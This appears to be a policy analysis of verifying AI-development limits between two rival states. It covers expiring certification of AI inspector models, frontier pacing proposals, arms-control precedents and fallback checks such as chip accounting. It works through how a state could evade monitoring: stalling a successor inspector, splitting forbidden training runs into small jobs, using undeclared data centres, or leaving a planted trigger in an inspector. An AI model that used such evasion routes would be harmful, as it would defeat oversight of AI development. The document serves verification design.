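Suppose Country A is considering a forbidden training run. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, borrows a rule from cryptography that secret cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the run is worth 10 points to A and A would lose 15 by getting caught, A will refrain as long as the chance of detection is above two thirds.

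On the expiry date, the inspector still detects 90% of violations, the minimum that the parties accepted. If the odds of detection halve with each doubling of frontier capability, and capability doubles every four months, the detection rate falls to 82% after four months and 69% after eight. After about nine months it reaches 65%, and the run becomes worthwhile. A can reach that point without breaking any rule if it keeps finding problems with the successor.

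Country B will find it hard to tell whether Country A is stalling, because an honest host might raise the same objections out of fear that the new model would leak its secrets. American agencies held up a Russian camera for eight months over a similar worry.

### If the old inspector continues

Letting the old inspector continue after its certificate expires avoids a gap in coverage, and an honest dispute about its successor does little harm at first. But this default gives A the delay it wants and gives A's experts more time to study the old weights. B's main response is to threaten to leave the agreement, which is drastic for a dispute about test results.

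B may not even press for a successor. The same inspector examines B's data centres, so B also finds it easier to cheat as the months pass. The two governments could keep extending a certificate they both know is worthless, because each likes weak inspection at home and neither wants to admit that the agreement has stopped working.

A single extension of fixed length would limit the damage. In this example, the inspector would still detect about 84% of violations after three months.

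### If inspections stop

Suppose instead that the inspector shuts down on its expiry date, and that spies and informants alone would detect 20% of violations. The forbidden run is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7 points to A. If B responds by cheating too, and A loses 12 points as a result, A ends up 5 points worse off than if it had approved the successor, so it has a good reason to sign in time.

The threat fails if A has less to fear from B. For example, if A is so far ahead that it would lose only 4 points from B's cheating, it gains 3 points overall by letting the certificate lapse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar problem with agreements that require rivals to declare large training runs. A country that expects its lead to bring a lasting advantage has little incentive to join, although a country that is behind may welcome the warning of its rivals' runs.

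This default also puts an honest government at a disadvantage. If B would keep to the limit even without inspections, A gains the full 7 points without having to announce that it is withdrawing from the agreement.

### If the old inspector keeps only its simpler tasks

Under this default, the inspector stops looking for hidden training runs when its certificate for that harder task expires, but it keeps comparing logs with a declaration. If certification were shortened to seven months, the certificate for comparing logs would last about a year and a half longer.

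After the first expiry, A could no longer exceed the limit openly in its logs, but it could split a forbidden run into many small jobs. Suppose splitting wastes enough computing to reduce the run's value from 10 points to 6. With a 20% chance of detection from other sources, A gains 6 − 3 = 3 points, compared with 7 if all inspections had stopped. B could also do less harm by cheating in the same way, so delay would offer A a smaller gain and carry less risk.

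The parties need to list the simpler tasks before the inspector enters service. Otherwise, once the certificate expired, A could argue that finding hidden runs had always been a simple task.

### If new frontier systems wait

The last default is to hold back any new system that is too far ahead of the inspector until a better inspector is ready. It is the only one of the four that slows frontier development.

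The parties would have to decide whether the delay applies to training or to use inside the company. Delaying only public releases would not be enough, because the frontier includes unreleased systems. The delay would cover models whose capability exceeds the inspector's by more than the tolerable gap, G. The parties would also argue over how large that difference is, because capability estimates for new models are so uncertain.

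How much the rule would slow the frontier depends on the age of the inspector. Just before a successor replaces it, the inspector's weights have been frozen for L + I months, where L is the certification lag and I is the recertification interval. An open-weight inspector was also about eight months behind the frontier when the parties froze it. The frontier can therefore advance by at most G doublings in L + I + 8 months, and the shortest doubling time the rule allows is

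(L + I + 8) ÷ G

The table applies this to the earlier estimates, with all times in months. Without the rule, the doubling time would be about four months.

| Task | Certification | L | I | G | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden training run | Middle estimate | 18 | 6 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Find a hidden training run | Shortened | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Judge what a stronger model can do | Middle estimate | 18 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
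| Judge what a stronger model can do | Shortened | 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 8.8 |

If the inspector only has to find hidden training runs, shortened certification would not slow the frontier. If it has to judge stronger models, the frontier would move at less than half its normal pace even with shortened certification, and at a quarter of its normal pace with the middle estimate. These figures assume that open-weight models stay eight months behind. If open-weight models caught up while the frontier was held back, the parties could start from better inspectors and the frontier could move faster.

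If both countries hold back new models until the successor inspector is approved, this changes who gains from delay. Suppose new models are worth 3 points a month to A, which is ahead, and 2 to B. Each month of waiting then loses A 3 points and B 2. If each country cares only about its own progress, both want to approve the successor quickly, and developers on both sides have a reason to help pay for faster certification. But if B cares mainly about catching up, it gains a point a month on A by stalling.

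The rule makes secret development more rewarding. If A kept developing models in a secret laboratory while B waited, A's lead would grow by 3 points a month, compared with 1 point if neither had to wait. The rule therefore requires better ways of detecting undeclared development than the other defaults do.

A fixed limit on the wait would reduce the gain from stalling. For example, the old inspector could keep its simpler tasks while models too far ahead of it waited up to six months for its successor. If there were still none by then, the models could be deployed under the checks that don't need an up-to-date inspector.

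### Proposals to slow the frontier

The main 2026 proposals for slowing AI are meant instead to give safety work time to catch up. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that the technical and governance tools to prevent this don't exist.

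In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on frontier companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). The same month, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and for their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states where possible. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer.

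In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a more specific plan for US legislation. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment and has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

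A wait of 60 to 90 days is too short to certify an inspector. The low estimate for L is six months and the middle estimate is 18 months. Even shortened certification takes seven months. The agency could close this gap by extending the wait, but the plan doesn't make an extension depend on whether an inspector is ready.

The wait also restricts only one use of a new model. The company may have finished training it, in which case the frontier has already moved. The wait could help an inspector only later, if it slows progress on the models that follow.

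Two analyses suggest that this help would be modest. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker.

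At a doubling time of four months, 126 days is about one doubling. The parties would gain those 126 days once, spread over the whole period up to superintelligence, not at every renewal. Both analyses depend on the same group's assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development, so they don't independently confirm each other.

An OpenAI plan comes closer to making new systems wait for an inspector. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on capability, with companies proving that their safeguards work before they cross the next threshold. Such a wait lasts as long as the proof takes, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept the proof.

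### Objections to waiting

The most common objection to waiting is that whoever waits will lose to somebody who doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everybody may be safer if all slow down, but any company or country that slows down alone risks losing. Even short waits matter. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

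Amodei answers the objection about losing to China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lifland thinks safety will require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The objection has less force against a rule inside a US-China agreement, because both countries would have to wait. It would still apply to any capable country that had not joined.

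Others think the proposed waits are much too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, waiting 14 days after each would gain 84 days. Häggström also criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan doesn't work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. A rule that applied only to models far ahead of the inspector would spare those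 small models. But it could still favour established companies, which would keep selling their approved models while a new competitor's better one waited for approval.

The hardest objection to answer is that a country could develop AI without declaring it. Researchers in a declared data centre could secretly use a model before they are allowed to. Engineers are working on checks for this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that such tools might verify that a model running on certain chips for internal research has passed particular tests. Amodo is a hardware firm building a pilot system, so it has an interest in the success of such tools. A country could also run a model in a data centre it has never declared, which no check on declared chips would reveal.

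### How much proof is enough?

The parties may agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether a successor model is good enough. Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, argues that technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable answers but that politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither country derived its number from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

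Requiring an inspector to detect 90% of violations would be a similar political choice. Tests could show whether a candidate met that requirement, but not whether 90% was enough.

Opponents of an agreement can also use genuine doubts to keep raising the standard. Daley's example is muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but estimates of how well a cheat could use it depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and other signs that would give the test away. Opponents of a test ban picked the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

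In Daley's account, doubts about AI agreements would reinforce themselves. The host fears spying and restricts access, which leaves the monitor less certain. The monitor's domestic critics then demand stronger proof, which requires more access and makes the host more afraid of spying. Better AI tools can make this worse, because a tool that finds more violations in a set of records can also be used to infer more secrets from them.

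Each renewal gives opponents a new chance to raise the standard, and a seven-month interval would give them that chance almost twice a year. The parties could reduce this risk by fixing the pass marks for several successors at once, and by requiring anyone who objects to a candidate to supply an input that makes it fail. A government then could not block a successor merely by describing a possible flaw, although a planted trigger could still exist without anyone finding it.

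Daley recommends similar measures for verification in general: agreeing beforehand which kinds of cheating to test for, disclosing who pays for the tests, having independent teams repeat them, and stating the uncertainty in the results. Secret work would go to a panel that both sides trust. Daley expects this to slow the cycle of doubt but not stop it.

Daley also argues that AI needs "short, revisable cycles" of joint testing, unlike the two decades that the Group of Scientific Experts spent on test-ban monitoring. These could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises, before governments commit to a position. Companies, chip makers and independent scientists would test what a system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. For an inspector model, short cycles would make each decision less important, because the parties could approve a candidate for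 a few months and investigate any remaining doubt before the next decision. But they would also give the parties more chances to obstruct approval, unless a candidate that passes enters service automatically.

### Who should decide on renewals

Existing treaties suggest that two rival states would probably keep the decision for themselves. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed 99 ways of checking compliance in 31 arms control agreements, using a database at Uppsala University. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases (95%). In agreements with more members, they did so in 53% of cases, while a body set up by the treaty did the checking in 26% and an existing outside body in 21%.

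In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari offer an explanation based on the same database. Two states can organise inspections of each other, but hundreds would find this very hard to coordinate. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

Neutral bodies seem to matter most when one state accuses another. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections (those prompted by a suspicion of cheating) in the database, but only 21% of all checks. Thirteen is a small sample, and most of the institutions belonged to treaties with many members, so the pattern may reflect treaty size more than a preference for neutral inspectors. The data cover who inspects, but not who approves the inspectors' equipment.

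For a US-China agreement, the most realistic arrangement may be a joint technical panel with a default in favour of renewal. A successor that passed the agreed tests would enter service unless both governments voted against it, though either could still leave the agreement. The other default rules would matter less, since they would apply only when no candidate had passed. It would be difficult to persuade the governments to give up their individual vetoes, because each would have to let a model it distrusted read its secrets. One compromise would let the host alone block a successor over a demonstrated leak, but the host's own new systems would then have to wait.

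Under a larger treaty, a permanent body could run the tests and decide. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation for AI, partly modelled on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. They expect staffing to be difficult, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

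They also suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, because states have historically avoided accusing a country that has a powerful protector. The parties could also have recertification start automatically whenever the frontier had advanced by an agreed number of doublings. Nobody would then have to accuse a rival of cheating to ask for a better inspector.

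### Checks that need no up-to-date inspector

Some of the work can continue without an AI inspector. In chip accounting, the parties count the chips in each declared data centre and compare the computing those chips could have done with the computing the host declares. Baker and colleagues describe how power meters and other sensors could be used to estimate the total computing. A large amount of unaccounted-for computing would show that the host was hiding something.

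Chip accounting can't show what the chips computed or how capable the resulting model is. Cankaya expects totals to be too coarse to stop covert development, even if they separate training from everyday use of finished models. Daley points out that models can also gain new abilities without further training if they use more computing power when they run.

Re-running declared workloads gives more detail. In Cankaya's design, network taps record the data passing between chips. The host keeps the records, and the monitor receives only signed hashes of them. Later, the monitor picks records at random, and the host has to enter them into a sealed facility that repeats the calculation and compares the results. Ordinary software can do the comparison, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how far frontier AI has advanced.

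The monitor needs to repeat only a small sample of the work to have a good chance of catching a large violation. If it re-runs one in a thousand pieces of work, it has a more than 99% chance of picking at least one of 5,000 false records, but only a 39% chance if there are 500. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because a hardware fault or a software error could also cause one. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the usual rate of false alarms and agree on a procedure for investigating them.

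A successful re-run shows that the host ran the declared code on the declared data, but not whether the work was dangerous. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. The technology is also at an early stage. Amodo is running its pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, and the startup Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its checks in a research cluster and publish the results, including failures.

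Human inspectors can count equipment, examine seals and interview staff, and governments have long experience with them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching every truck that left. But people watching the gate of a data centre would learn little, because someone can send a model out over a cable. They couldn't read millions of records either, and the host would not want them to see the most important ones.

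These checks would not reveal an undeclared data centre unless an interview happened to produce a lead, so the parties would still need intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but how well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever is responsible.

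The fallbacks also can't establish what a new model can do. Human experts could test it, but they would need the kind of access the host wanted to avoid by agreeing to an inspector model. If the host refuses, the remaining choices are to allow the new model to be used untested or to delay its use.
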